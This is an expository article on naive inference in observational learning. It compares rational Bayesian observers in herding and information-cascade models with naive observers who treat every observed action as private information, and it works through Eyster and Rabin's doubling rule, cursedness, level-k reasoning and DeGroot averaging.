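# Naive inference in observational learning: treating every observed action as private information

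## Learning from other people's choices: the setting and the rational observer

In observational learning, also known as social learning, people draw conclusions from what others choose to do. A diner choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants looks at which one is busier. A farmer waits to see whether the neighbours plant a new kind of seed. These choices carry information because the people who made them may have known something that the observer does not. But many of those people were also watching others, so the information in their choices overlaps.

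The economic theory of observational learning goes back to two independent papers from 1992, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Both assume that people allow correctly for the overlap in the information behind the actions they observe. Later economists dropped that assumption and studied naive inference, the error of treating each observed action as if it rested only on the actor's private information. They measured the effects of this error by comparison with a rational observer, who applies Bayes' rule, knows how others came to act and assumes that they are rational too.

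### The sequential model

In the standard model, the state of the world is unknown and has two possible values, such as "restaurant A is better" and "restaurant B is better". Everyone begins with the same prior probabilities. Each person then receives a private signal, a piece of evidence about the state that only she sees. Signals are right more often than wrong, and they are independent given the state, so one person's misleading signal does not make the next person's more likely to mislead.

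People act one at a time in a fixed order. Each sees all the earlier actions but none of the signals behind them. Everyone has the same preference for the action that fits the state, and nobody gains or loses from what others do. Other people's choices therefore matter only for what they reveal about the state, which excludes other reasons for uniform behaviour, such as a taste for conformity or penalties for deviants.

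The arithmetic is easiest in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two states' probabilities, because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, which gives log odds of 0, and each signal is right 75 percent of the time. A signal for A is then three times as likely if A is better as if B is better, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10. One such signal makes A 75 percent likely. Two bring the log odds to 2.20 and the probability to 90 percent. A signal for B subtracts 1.10, so only the number of A signals minus the number of B signals matters.

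If people could see one another's signals, they would soon learn the truth. When A is better, each new signal adds 1.10 to the log-odds for A three times in four and subtracts 1.10 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.55. After 100 people the expected total is about 55, which is practically certainty. Learning is harder when people see only one another's actions.

### Two restaurants

The standard illustration is now an example in Banerjee's introduction, supplied by an anonymous referee. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The prior probability that A is better is 51 percent. Ninety-nine people have signals favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first.

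The first diner goes to A, and the second infers that the first had a signal for A. The second diner's own signal favours B and is of equal quality, so the two signals cancel and she follows the prior, which favours A. She would also have chosen A with a signal for A, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. The third diner is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after her, and they all go to A. If the signals are 75 percent accurate, the public evidence makes A about 76 percent likely when the hundredth diner arrives, and all of it comes from the prior and the first diner's choice. The hundred signals taken together would make B almost certain.

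If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, and so would the rest. Her actual choice is sensible for her, but the people after her can't learn her signal from it. Banerjee calls this harm to later diners the herd externality.

Bikhchandani and his co-authors study a choice between adopting and rejecting some practice, with equal priors, so neither option is favored at the start. A later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), gives a slightly simpler version in which a person who is exactly undecided follows her own signal. The example below describes that version in terms of restaurants.

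The first person follows her signal. The second person also follows his, because if it agrees with her choice he has two reasons to copy her, and if it disagrees he is undecided and goes with his own signal. Both choices therefore reveal the signals behind them. If both chose A, the third person starts with log odds of 2.20 in favor of A. A signal for B would lower them only to 1.10, so she chooses A whatever her signal. If the first two chose differently, their evidence cancels and the third person is in the same position as the first. This repeats with each pair until one restaurant is two choices ahead.

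From then on people are in an information cascade, in which they rationally act the same whatever their private signals. An action changes an observer's log odds by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if A is better to its probability if B is better. Inside a cascade both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A rational observer who sees a hundred people in a row go to A has therefore learned exactly as much as one who saw only the first two, and her estimate stays at 90 percent.

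Cascades start early and are often wrong. If signals are 75 percent accurate, the first two people agree, and so start a cascade, 62.5 percent of the time. With signals of accuracy p, the eventual cascade is correct with probability p²/(p² + (1−p)²), which is 90 percent in this example. In the original version, people toss a coin when undecided, which makes the second action less revealing and lowers the figure to 81 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove that with any finite set of imperfect signals, a cascade almost certainly begins eventually. As long as people use their own signals, their actions add to the evidence available to those who follow, until it outweighs any single signal and people stop using their own.

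Cascades are fragile because the evidence stops growing. One public announcement about as informative as a single private signal can make people rely on their own signals again, even after a million have conformed. In the 1992 calculations for signals that are correct 75 percent of the time, the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade rises from 81 percent without public releases to 86 percent with an average of one release per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

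### Why rich settings remove wrong herds

A herd forms when everyone from some point on takes the same action. In the restaurant example, a wrong herd survives because choices are coarse. A diner who is 76 percent sure of A and one who is 99 percent sure both choose A, so observers can't tell how sure each was. In a rich setting, where actions or signals are fine-grained enough, rational observers learn the truth in the long run.

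Lee (1993), in *On the Convergence of Informational Cascades*, established the necessary and sufficient condition for actions to converge to the one that is best in the true state. One way to get this convergence is through fine-grained actions. If each person can choose from a continuous range, and the best choice shifts with every small change in belief, each action reveals the actor's belief and no signal is lost.

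The second half of that condition also matters. Suppose that people choose a number as close as possible to the state, which is 0 or 1, but may not go above 3/4. Everyone who thinks state 1 is more than 75 percent likely then picks 3/4. If signals are right 75 percent of the time, a lead of two signals for state 1 is enough to start a cascade, as with the two restaurants. People can also settle on a wrong option in Banerjee's formal model. They choose from a continuum of options, but only the correct one pays anything, so they have no reason to compromise between options.

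The other route keeps actions coarse but allows strong signals. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) analyses rational learning from a limited set of actions, and its results depend on whether signals have bounded strength. Take a signal s between 0 and 1 whose density is 1/2 + s in one state and 3/2 − s in the other. No value of s favours either state by more than three to one, so the signal is bounded. If the densities are instead 2s and 2 − 2s, the ratio between them has no limit, and someone will, rarely, receive evidence at odds of a thousand to one.

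With unbounded signals, a wrong herd cannot last. If people keep choosing A when B is better, someone eventually receives a signal for B strong enough to outweigh the whole run of A choices, and chooses B. Those after her saw the same earlier choices, so they can infer how strong her signal must have been. Each further choice of A is also evidence for A, because people deviate from the run more often when B is better. As long as public belief stays short of certainty, every action carries some evidence, and over an infinite sequence of people that evidence identifies the better choice. People still end up in a herd on the correct action, but they are never in a cascade, because a strong enough signal would have led any of them to deviate.

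These results describe the very long run. The 2021 survey points out that learning can be extremely slow when strong signals are rare, and that no data could distinguish extremely rare signals from signals that do not exist. The results also depend on shared preferences. Smith and Sørensen find that when tastes differ, beliefs can settle where nobody can learn anything decisive from past choices and people of each type keep splitting between two actions. The clean dividing line between bounded and unbounded signals is specific to settings with two states. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* explains that with more states, whether people learn depends on their preferences as well as their information.

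### The latest action is enough

The simplest setting for comparing rational with naive learners has both rich signals and rich actions. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) let the state ω be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Person t sees all earlier actions, receives a signal sₜ of possibly unlimited strength, and chooses a number aₜ between 0 and 1. Her payoff is −(aₜ − ω)², so she maximises her expected payoff by choosing the probability she assigns to state 1. The signal is scaled so that sₜ is the probability of state 1 given that signal alone.

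Write L(x) for the log odds ln(x/(1−x)). The first person has only her signal, so L(a₁) = L(s₁). The second recovers that signal from her action and adds his own: L(a₂) = L(s₁) + L(s₂). The third could try to unpick both earlier actions, but need not, because the second person's action already contains both signals. She can take his stated probability as her own starting point and add what she knows. The same holds for everyone after her:

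L(aₜ) = L(aₜ₋₁) + L(sₜ) = L(s₁) + L(s₂) + … + L(sₜ).

A rational person in this line needs only the latest action and her own signal. Suppose the first three signals are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30. The first person names 0.75. The second multiplies odds of 3 by odds of 1.5, gets 4.5, and names 0.82. The third multiplies 4.5 by 3/7 and names 0.66. She can see the first person's 0.75 but gives it no separate weight, so each signal counts exactly once.

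The rule holds only when people act one at a time, share a common prior, see the action of the person immediately before them, and take actions that fully reveal their beliefs. When any of these conditions fails, earlier actions can deserve some weight, and sometimes that weight is negative.

Eyster and Rabin simulated a line of rational people whose signals have the unbounded densities given above. When state 1 is true, the first person names a number above 0.95 about 10 percent of the time, the fifth does so 72 percent of the time, and the tenth 94 percent. The chance of a confident error, meaning a number of 0.05 or less, peaks at 0.7 percent with the third person and falls to 0.2 percent by the tenth.

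### How often can a rational observer be confident and wrong?

Those low rates of confident error are no accident of the example. Eyster and Rabin prove a bound that covers every model with two states and correct Bayesian updating. Let π be the prior probability of state 1. The probability that a given person believes in state 1 with probability at least q, when state 0 is true, is at most

(π/(1−π)) · ((1−q)/q).

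The proof takes a few lines. Let E be the event that her information leads her to a belief of q or more. Given E, the probability of state 1 must itself be at least q, since it is an average of beliefs that are all that high. Bayes' rule in odds form then gives

(π/(1−π)) · Pr(E | state 1)/Pr(E | state 0) ≥ q/(1−q).

Rearranging, Pr(E | state 0) is at most (π/(1−π)) · ((1−q)/q) · Pr(E | state 1), and the last factor cannot exceed 1.

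With equal priors and q = 0.99, the bound is 1/99, or about 1 percent. Suppose state 1 is true in 9,900 cases and state 0 in another 9,900. If an observer's beliefs are calibrated, then when she is 99 percent sure of state 1, she must be right 99 times for each time she is wrong. She can be right at most 9,900 times, so she can be wrong at most 100 times, which is 1/99 of the cases where state 0 is true. The bound is higher when the prior favors state 1. If π is 0.9, she can be this confident and wrong in up to 9 percent of the cases where state 0 is true.

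The bound also holds in the restaurant cascade. Its members are 90 percent confident, which gives a bound of 1/9, or 11 percent, and they are wrong 10 percent of the time. As q approaches 1, the bound shrinks to zero, so rational observers never become certain of a false state. When signals are unbounded, beliefs cannot settle short of certainty, so they must settle on the true state.

The bound also limits wrong herds when actions are only moderately fine. Suppose people choose among n + 1 evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, priors are equal, and the strongest possible signal for state 0 still leaves state 1 with probability r. The chance that everyone settles on 1 when the truth is 0 is then at most (r/(1−r)) · 1/(2n−1). For r = 0.05, this limit is 5.3 percent with two actions and 1.1 percent with four. The paper's text gives the second figure as well under 1 percent, lower than its formula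 gives. Finer actions help because people must be more confident before they all choose the extreme one.

A rational observer also cannot lose, on average, by looking at what others do, because she can ignore it. Rational herds are wasteful because the group fails to use information that its members hold. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Rational herds can often be wrong, but only if their members are unsure. If a society is frequently certain of something false, its members must therefore be misreading their evidence.

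## The naive inference rule and the rules it resembles

In naive inference, an observer treats each action she sees as the actor's best response to his own private signal, overlooking that he was learning from others too. Eyster and Rabin introduced the rule in their 2010 paper as best response trailing naive inference, or BRTNI. A person who follows it in a line of decision makers chooses what would be best for her if each predecessor had acted on his signal alone.

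A naive observer knows the prior probabilities and how accurate the signals are. She also understands that other people choose sensibly given what they believe, so she can work back from an action to the belief behind it. Her mistake is to attribute that belief entirely to the person's own signal, even if, for example, the second diner chose restaurant A partly because the first did. The error begins with the third person in line, because the first has nobody to observe and the second sees only the first, who did act on her signal alone.

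Eyster and Rabin interpret the rule as limited attention. They consider it psychologically unlikely that people believe others ignore what they see. Instead, someone looking at a crowd fails to think through how each member reacted to the people already there, though if asked, she might readily agree that they had looked around too. False belief and inattention give the same predictions in the model, but they suggest different remedies. Evidence about how other people decide might correct a false belief, while a reminder may be enough for an inattentive observer.

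In a second version of the rule, people choose repeatedly. Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021), in *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*, call it quasi-Bayesian updating and also give axioms that support it. Their model has a network of people who choose between two actions in every period and see what their neighbours chose in the period before. In the first period everyone acts on a private signal. From then on, each person looks at the latest actions in her neighbourhood N, which includes herself, and chooses the action x that maximises

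E[u(x, ω) | the first-period actions in N were a_N],

where u is her payoff, ω is the state and a_N is the list of actions she has just seen. In other words, she treats the latest actions as if they were first-period ones. In the second period this is correct, because her neighbours have so far acted only on their signals. From the third period on it is generally wrong.

Suppose that signals are right two times in three, and that a woman chose B in the first period while her two neighbours chose A. Each choice for A doubles the odds in its favour and each choice for B halves them, so she arrives at 2 to 1 for A and switches. If her neighbours stay with A, she now sees three A choices, including her own. She reads them as three signals for A and puts the odds at 8 to 1, although she has received no new evidence. When Eyster and Rabin let the same people act several times, each person remembers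 what her own earlier action already took into account, so she does not make this further mistake.

### Same choices, different beliefs

The difference between naive and rational inference is easiest to see in the two-restaurant game with equal priors and signals that are right two times in three. As before, anyone who is exactly undecided follows her own signal. The table gives an observer's odds for A after an unbroken run of A choices, before she accounts for her own signal.

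| A choices in a row | Naive observer | Rational observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 (67 percent) | 2 to 1 (67 percent) |
| 2 | 4 to 1 (80 percent) | 4 to 1 (80 percent) |
| 3 | 8 to 1 (89 percent) | 4 to 1 (80 percent) |
| 5 | 32 to 1 (97 percent) | 4 to 1 (80 percent) |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 (99.9 percent) | 4 to 1 (80 percent) |

The rational observer stops updating after the second choice, when the cascade begins, while the naive observer keeps doubling the odds on A. Yet the two may never act differently. If the sixth person has a signal for B, it halves her odds on A to 16 to 1 if she is naive and 2 to 1 if she is rational, so she goes to A either way.

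The same holds for any order of signals in this game. Naive and rational observers draw the same conclusions until a cascade begins. From then on, both copy the majority, and further copying only makes the naive observer more confident.

The difference in beliefs matters even where the choices agree. With these signals, one herd in five forms on the worse restaurant, whether its members are rational or naive. Rational members are 80 percent confident, which matches how often they are right. Naive members are more than 99 percent sure once one restaurant leads by seven choices, and the lead keeps growing. When B is better, a fifth of naive groups therefore become more than 99 percent sure of A, while the chance that rational observers make this error is at most about 1 percent. Eyster and Rabin point out that naive observers end up certain even if signals are so weak that almost half of all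 herds are wrong.

An experimenter who records only choices between A and B in this game cannot tell the two kinds of observer apart. Eyster and Rabin complain that researchers have generally collected their data in settings like this one. An experimenter can distinguish the two kinds of observer by, for example, asking people how sure they are or offering them a finer set of choices.

Suppose that after five A choices everyone hears a public report for B that is as informative as one private signal. If a rational person's own signal also favours B, the report and her signal together lower her odds on A from 4:1 to 1:1, and she follows her signal. A naive person with the same signal lowers her odds from 32:1 to 8:1 and still chooses A. She would need four such reports to follow her own signal, or 99 after a hundred A choices.

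### Cursed inference

Some observers infer too little from what others do. Eyster and Rabin had earlier studied this error, called cursed inference, in settings such as auctions. A bidder for drilling rights wins only if everyone else bids less, which suggests that the others had less favourable information about the site. If she neglects this link between their information and their bids, she will tend to pay too much.

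In observational learning, a fully cursed person learns nothing from other people's actions and follows her own signal. Eyster and Rabin (2009), in *Rational and Naive Herding*, also describe partial cursedness, using a number χ between 0 and 1. When an action reveals someone's signal, the observer gives weight 1 − χ to what it reveals and weight χ to what she believed before. For example, suppose an observer with no signal of her own starts at 50 percent and sees one person choose A. If she were rational, she would now think A 67 percent likely to be better. If she is half-cursed (χ = 1/2), she moves only half that distance, to 58 percent.

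*Naive Herding* (Eyster and Rabin, 2008) builds on this idea to define naive inference formally. A naive player responds optimally to the belief that all the other players respond in a fully cursed way. She draws inferences from their actions but doesn't take into account that they did the same.

A person can be both cursed and naive, even though cursed people give others' actions too little weight and naive people seem to give them too much. Cursedness limits how much she learns from other people overall, while naive inference makes her give early signals too much weight relative to later ones. With equal priors, someone who is naive and half-cursed can never become more than 75 percent sure from others' actions alone, but she can become nearly that sure of the wrong state.

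Eyster and Rabin expect cursedness to be weaker when people watch others act one after another. Someone who sees another person choose one restaurant over another will almost inevitably wonder why, whereas a bidder in a sealed auction has to imagine what rival bids would mean before she sees any. Most of their evidence for cursed inference comes from games where everyone moves at once. Their argument is an intuition outside their formal models, and it does not rule out partial cursedness when people observe others in sequence.

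### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models classify people by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player responds optimally to level 0, and a level-2 player responds optimally to level 1. The behavior of every higher level therefore depends on the rule given to level 0.

Economists have matched naive inference to different levels of level-k reasoning because they define level-0 players differently, though the labels describe the same step of reasoning. Eyster and Rabin use the common assumption that level-0 players act at random whatever their information. Those actions reveal nothing, so level-1 players follow their own signals, and level-2 players read every action as a private signal. This makes naive inference level 2. Mueller-Frank and Neri start with level-0 players who act on their private signals, so someone who responds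 to them is level 1. They call the match loose because their level-1 player receives no private signal.

In a simple line of decision makers, level-2 players, as Eyster and Rabin define them, behave exactly like naive observers. The two theories can predict different behavior when people also care directly about what others do. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin imagine diners in London's West End who can behave well or badly once inside a restaurant. Nobody wants to behave badly, but if someone did, the next diner's enjoyment of the spectacle would outweigh the quality of the food.

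A level-1 diner thinks that the person ahead of her behaves at random, so she sees an even chance of a spectacle and follows him in regardless of her signal. A level-2 diner expects others to follow regardless of their signals, so she learns nothing about the food from where they go and relies on her own signal. By contrast, in a stricter version of naive inference, people respond to an equilibrium in which nobody misbehaves and everyone follows a private signal. The naive diner therefore treats each choice as evidence about the food and joins the herd. The basic BRTNI definition permits herding here but doesn't require it, because it doesn't specify how she expects others to behave inside.

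The example is admittedly contrived, but it separates two mistakes that level-k models combine. A level-k player can be wrong about what others will do and about what their actions reveal. Naive inference is meant to capture the second mistake, but the first could matter in markets where crowding or queues affect people directly.

### Persuasion by repetition

A person can also overcount evidence because she keeps hearing it. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. In their model, a person's influence on the group's opinion depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate her information is. In a line of diners, persuasion bias would produce the same growing confidence as naive inference, because diners would treat each new choice of A as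 another recommendation.

The two rules give different results when people's choices repeat information from a public source. Suppose all the diners have read the same review, which puts the odds at 2 to 1 for A, and none of them has private information. Ten people go to A. A naive observer knows that they read the review and that it was reason enough to go, so she infers that they had no other information, and her odds stay at 2 to 1. If she counted the review and all ten choices as separate evidence of equal strength, her odds would be 2,048 to 1.

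A naive observer can recognize that a choice reveals nothing even when the diners have private signals. If the review puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of A and signals are right two times in three, a diner with a signal for B still thinks A is twice as likely to be the better restaurant. Every diner would therefore choose A with either signal, and the naive observer can work this out by considering one diner with one signal and the review. Eyster and Rabin give a similar example in *Naive Herding*. Signals put the probability of state 1 at either 0.4 or 0.6, and people must name whichever of 0.1 and 0.6 is closer to their belief. Everyone names 0.6, so naive observers learn nothing from it however often they see it.

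A naive observer counts evidence that reached everyone directly only once, but she overcounts private signals that passed from one person to the next through their actions. Real people may well overcount both. Eyster and Rabin suspect that seeing more and more people do something is persuasive in its own right, and that their model misses this effect.

### DeGroot averaging

In studies of social networks, a common alternative is the rule that Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' previous opinions. If x_j is person j's opinion and w_ij is the weight that person i gives it, her new opinion is

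x_i(new) = Σ_j w_ij x_j, with Σ_j w_ij = 1.

Because the weights sum to one, the new opinion cannot be more extreme than the most extreme opinion being averaged. Suppose a woman and three neighbours each have one signal for A, and so each think A 67 percent likely to be better. Averaging leaves her at 67 percent, while naive inference adds up the four signals and gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Naive inference is correct here because the four opinions are independent. It gives each opinion a weight of one on the log-odds scale, so the weights sum to four, and they would sum to more with more people. Agreement therefore makes a naive observer more confident, even when it results from copying.

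The two rules do coincide when people estimate a quantity. Mueller-Frank and Neri describe a case in which the state can be any number, nothing is known about it in advance, and each person's signal is the true value plus normally distributed noise. Everyone first reports her signal. If the noise is equally large for everyone, the best estimate from reports of 70, 74 and 78 is their average, 74. More reports that agree with this average would make the estimate more precise but would not change it. A naive person therefore uses weights that sum to one in this setting, though she can still give some people's signals too much weight once the reports start to influence one another.

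Mueller-Frank and Neri's main criticism of DeGroot's rule is that the averaging formula is somewhat arbitrary. Quasi-Bayesian updating, by contrast, depends on the information people have. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option. If B is better, half of all people receive evidence that makes them choose B, but if A is better, only 1 percent do. One B choice then multiplies the odds for B by 50, while one A choice only about halves them. A quasi-Bayesian person who saw five A choices and one B choice would choose B. Averaging with fixed weights gives a neighbour's choice the same weight whichever option he picks.

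### The case for a simple rule

Naive inference is simpler than rational inference because the observer doesn't need to know who saw whom. A rational observer has to work out which signals lie behind each action, so she needs to know the order of moves and what each person could see. In a network where people act repeatedly, she must also use the reactions of people she observes to draw conclusions about people she never observes. Mueller-Frank and Neri cite field studies in which people knew little about who was linked to whom beyond their own contacts. This was true in villages, and even in networks of 36 and 25 members.

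The naive observer needs only a list of actions, in any order. If she sees only the latest action, her mistake may not affect her choice. Eyster and Rabin prove that in their rich setting, where each action reveals the actor's belief, naive people who see only their immediate predecessor's action choose exactly as rational people do. Each naive person attributes her predecessor's belief to a single signal, when it combines all the signals so far, but she sees no earlier actions that would lead her to count those signals again.

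Naive inference still requires people to know the prior, the accuracy of signals and everyone's payoffs, and to apply Bayes' rule to what they see. The case for it is stronger when it is compared with full rationality. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2016) call the rationality needed to fully discount copied choices "extremely unrealistic". Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that rational models assume two states and shared preferences largely to keep the analysis manageable, and that naive inference is tractable enough to drop these assumptions.

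The naive inference rule has no parameter that researchers can adjust after seeing the data, so its predictions are easy to refute. Eyster and Rabin accept that its pure form is too extreme to describe everyone. To measure the extent of naivety, they recommend less extreme versions combined with other errors.

### Actions that one signal cannot explain

A harder objection is that a naive observer will sometimes see actions she believes are impossible. Suppose signals are right two times in three and people state how likely they think A is. The first two people get signals for A, so the first says 67 percent and the second says 80. No single signal could justify 80 percent, so an observer who thinks the second person used only his own signal gave this statement a probability of zero. Bayes' rule then doesn't determine what she should believe next.

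Eyster and Rabin avoid the problem in their main 2010 model by allowing signals of every possible strength, so that a single signal could explain any statement. For models with a limited range of signals, they propose that an observer who sees an action too extreme for any signal to explain assumes that the actor received the strongest possible signal. In their *Naive Herding*, the observer makes the same inference because she supposes that her predecessor was only partly cursed, and as cursed as his action allows.

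In the example, the third person correctly treats the statement of 80 percent as one signal for A. If her own signal favours B, she puts the odds at 2 to 1 and says 67 percent, as a rational person would. The fourth person takes her 67 percent for another signal for A. He thinks he has seen three signals for A and puts the odds at 8 to 1, when the correct odds are 2 to 1. After two initial signals for A, everyone will state at least 67 percent whatever their own signal, and those who follow will count each statement as a further signal for A. The repair determines what the observer believes, but she keeps making the same error.

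Allowing for signals of every strength doesn't remove the objection entirely, because a series of actions can be possible but extremely improbable. Eyster and Rabin note at the end of *Naive Herding* that a naive person whose last hundred predecessors all chose numbers close to 1 might ask whether each of them could have had such a strong signal. In the rich example from the previous section, a signal above 0.95 occurs about 10 percent of the time when state 1 is true, so the chance that ten people in a row receive one is about one in 13 billion. An observer who did this calculation would have good reason to doubt her assumptions about other people.

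The objection is weaker when actions are coarse and lines are short. In the restaurant game with signals that are right two times in three, five people in a row all get signals favoring the better restaurant 13 percent of the time, so a run of five identical choices looks unremarkable. For twenty people the figure is 0.03 percent, and a naive observer ought to wonder why nobody went to the other restaurant.

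How likely a naive observer is to question her assumption about others depends partly on why she is naive. If she believes that others ignore what they see, the evidence would contradict her belief. If she has never thought about how others learn, she may not compare their behaviour with any theory. Partial cursedness also makes the pattern of actions less suspicious. Eyster and Rabin show that when people have only two actions but signals of every strength, partly cursed naive people never settle completely on one action. A strong enough private signal can always make one of them deviate, so later observers continue to see the variety they would expect from people acting on their own signals.

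## How early signals are counted again and again

In the game with two restaurants, naive inference makes people too sure of choices they would have made anyway. With fine-grained actions, it also changes what they choose, because each person acts on an exaggerated belief and the next person treats that belief as if it reflected only private information. Eyster and Rabin worked out the consequences in their rich setting, where person t receives a signal sₜ and names aₜ, the probability she assigns to state 1.

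### The doubling rule

Let L(x) again stand for the log odds ln(x/(1−x)), and let Pₜ be the public log odds, meaning what person t concludes from other people's actions before she adds her own signal. A naive person thinks that each predecessor reported a separate signal, so she adds up their statements:

Pₜ = L(a₁) + … + L(aₜ₋₁), and L(aₜ) = Pₜ + L(sₜ).

The next person adds up the same statements and the latest one. But the latest statement already contains Pₜ, so Pₜ enters the sum twice:

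Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + L(aₜ) = 2Pₜ + L(sₜ).

The first two people make no mistake. The third counts the first signal twice, because the first person's action reflects it and the second person's action combines it with the second signal. The fourth counts it four times, once from the first person, once from the second and twice from the third. In general, person t gives the signal of an earlier person τ a weight of 2^(t−1−τ) and her own signal a weight of 1. The paper's introduction gives an exponent one higher, which does not match its count of four for the fourth person.

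By the tenth person, the first signal has a weight of 256. It always has half the total weight, the second has a quarter, and so on. A rational person would weight all the signals equally.

Suppose the first signal has log odds of −1, which puts the probability of state 1 at 27 percent, and each of the next five has log odds of +0.4, which alone would put that probability at 60 percent.

| Person | Signal | Naive log odds | Naive probability of state 1 | Rational log odds | Rational probability of state 1 |
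|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% | −1.0 | 27% |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 35% | −0.6 | 35% |
| 3 | +0.4 | −1.2 | 23% | −0.2 | 45% |
| 4 | +0.4 | −2.4 | 8% | +0.2 | 55% |
| 5 | +0.4 | −4.8 | 0.8% | +0.6 | 65% |
| 6 | +0.4 | −9.6 | 0.007% | +1.0 | 73% |

From the second person on, the naive log odds double at every step, moving further from state 1 even though every new signal favours state 1. A million more signals of +0.4 would not reverse this, because all the later signals together have only as much weight as the first signal of −1. Their weighted average would have to exceed +1 to outweigh it.

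### Why strong signals do not rescue the group

When rational people are heading for the wrong conclusion, a single very strong signal can correct them, because everyone who comes later can infer how strong it was. Naive people cannot infer this. In the example, the seventh person starts from public log odds of −19.6, so she needs a signal with odds of more than 325 million to one to favour state 1. Suppose she gets one with log odds of +20 and names 60 percent. A rational eighth person would start from her 60 percent. A naive one thinks she had a weak signal of +0.4, adds it to the −19.6 he gets from the first six people, and starts at −19.2, almost exactly where she started.

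Eyster and Rabin's Proposition 3 makes this general. For any number r below 1, there is a positive probability that every person in an infinite line names a number above r when state 0 is true. To see why, take r above 1/2 and let R = L(r). With positive probability, the first signal favours state 1 with log odds of at least 3R, so P₂ is at least 3R. Now suppose that no later person t receives a signal below −tR. Then

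P₃ = 2P₂ + L(s₂) > 6R − 2R = 4R,

P₄ = 2P₃ + L(s₃) > 8R − 3R = 5R,

and so on. Pₜ is always above (t+1)R. Even after person t adds her own signal, which is above −tR, her log odds are above R, and she names a number above r.

It remains to show that, with positive probability, every signal stays above this falling limit. Let Q be the average of the squared log odds of a signal, which is finite because the signal density is bounded. By Markov's inequality, the chance that person t's signal falls below the limit is at most Q/(tR)². The sum of 1/t² over all t is finite, so these chances shrink fast enough for every signal in the infinite line to have a positive probability of staying above the limit together. Although an infinite line contains signals of every strength, a very strong one may arrive after the limit has fallen too low for it to cross. The proof only requires the public log odds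 to grow linearly, but they roughly double with each person.

The result holds only if nobody has any chance of receiving a signal that settles the matter completely. Otherwise, someone would eventually receive one and naive people would learn the truth.

### Certainty at one extreme or the other

Proposition 4 states that naive beliefs always end at 0 or 1. Dividing the public log odds by 2^(t−1) gives

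L(s₁)/2 + L(s₂)/4 + L(s₃)/8 + … + L(sₜ₋₁)/2^(t−1).

Each new signal has half the weight of the one before, so this sum converges to a limit V, which is a weighted average of the log odds of all the signals. The public log odds grow like 2^(t−1) times V. People become certain of state 1 if V is positive and of state 0 if it is negative. In the example, V is −0.3 if the signals of +0.4 continue forever.

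People could remain undecided only if V were exactly 0, so the proof has to rule this out. Eyster and Rabin argued that the sum can equal 0 at a given step only if the newest signal exactly cancels everything before it. Signals vary continuously, so an exact cancellation has probability zero, and they concluded that the limit is not 0 either. In March 2026, Sánchez Peña pointed out in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... can have a limit of 0 without ever equaling 0.

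The repair splits V into the first signal's part, L(s₁)/2, and an independent remainder that comes from the later signals. For any value of the remainder, V is 0 only if the first signal takes the one value that cancels it, and a continuously distributed signal takes any given value with probability zero. V is therefore almost surely not 0, and the proposition holds. Sánchez Peña also fixed a smaller error, in which the original proof applied Chebyshev's inequality as if the average log odds were zero. Markov's inequality gives the same conclusion without that assumption.

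The formula for V also shows how much information a naive society uses. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, V has the same variance as a plain average of three signals. An infinite line of naive people is therefore about as reliable as three people who pool what they know, and exactly as reliable if the log odds are normally distributed. If each signal is only slightly better than a coin toss, three pooled signals are also only slightly better. This is why, as Eyster and Rabin say, it is easy to construct examples in which naive people become certain of the wrong state 49 percent of the time.

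### How often naive groups go wrong

Eyster and Rabin simulated a line of naive people using the same signal densities they had used for rational people, 2s when state 1 is true and 2(1−s) when state 0 is true. On average, a signal adds 1 to the log odds of the true state. The table shows how often people are nearly certain when state 1 is true.

| Person | Naive, 0.05 or less | Rational, 0.05 or less | Naive, above 0.95 | Rational, above 0.95 |
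|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 0.6% | 83% | 72% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 0.4% | 88% | 85% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 0.2% | 89% | 94% |

By the tenth person, about 11 percent of naive people are nearly certain of the wrong state, compared with 0.2 percent of rational people. A rational observer who starts from equal odds can be 95 percent sure of the wrong state at most 5.3 percent of the time. Naive people exceed that limit at the fifth person.

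Naive people also make up their minds sooner. The tenth naive person is nearly certain of one state or the other 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent for the tenth rational person. Up to the seventh person, naive people are more likely than rational ones to be nearly certain of the truth. Rational people then overtake them because they keep learning, while lines of naive people that start badly never recover.

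More independent evidence at the start makes a wrong herd less likely. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin let two people act at the same time in each round. The weight on early rounds then triples from one round to the next instead of doubling, yet the share of wrong herds falls from 11 to 8 percent because two people's signals now share the first round's weight. The limiting weighted average has the same variance as a simple average of four signals.

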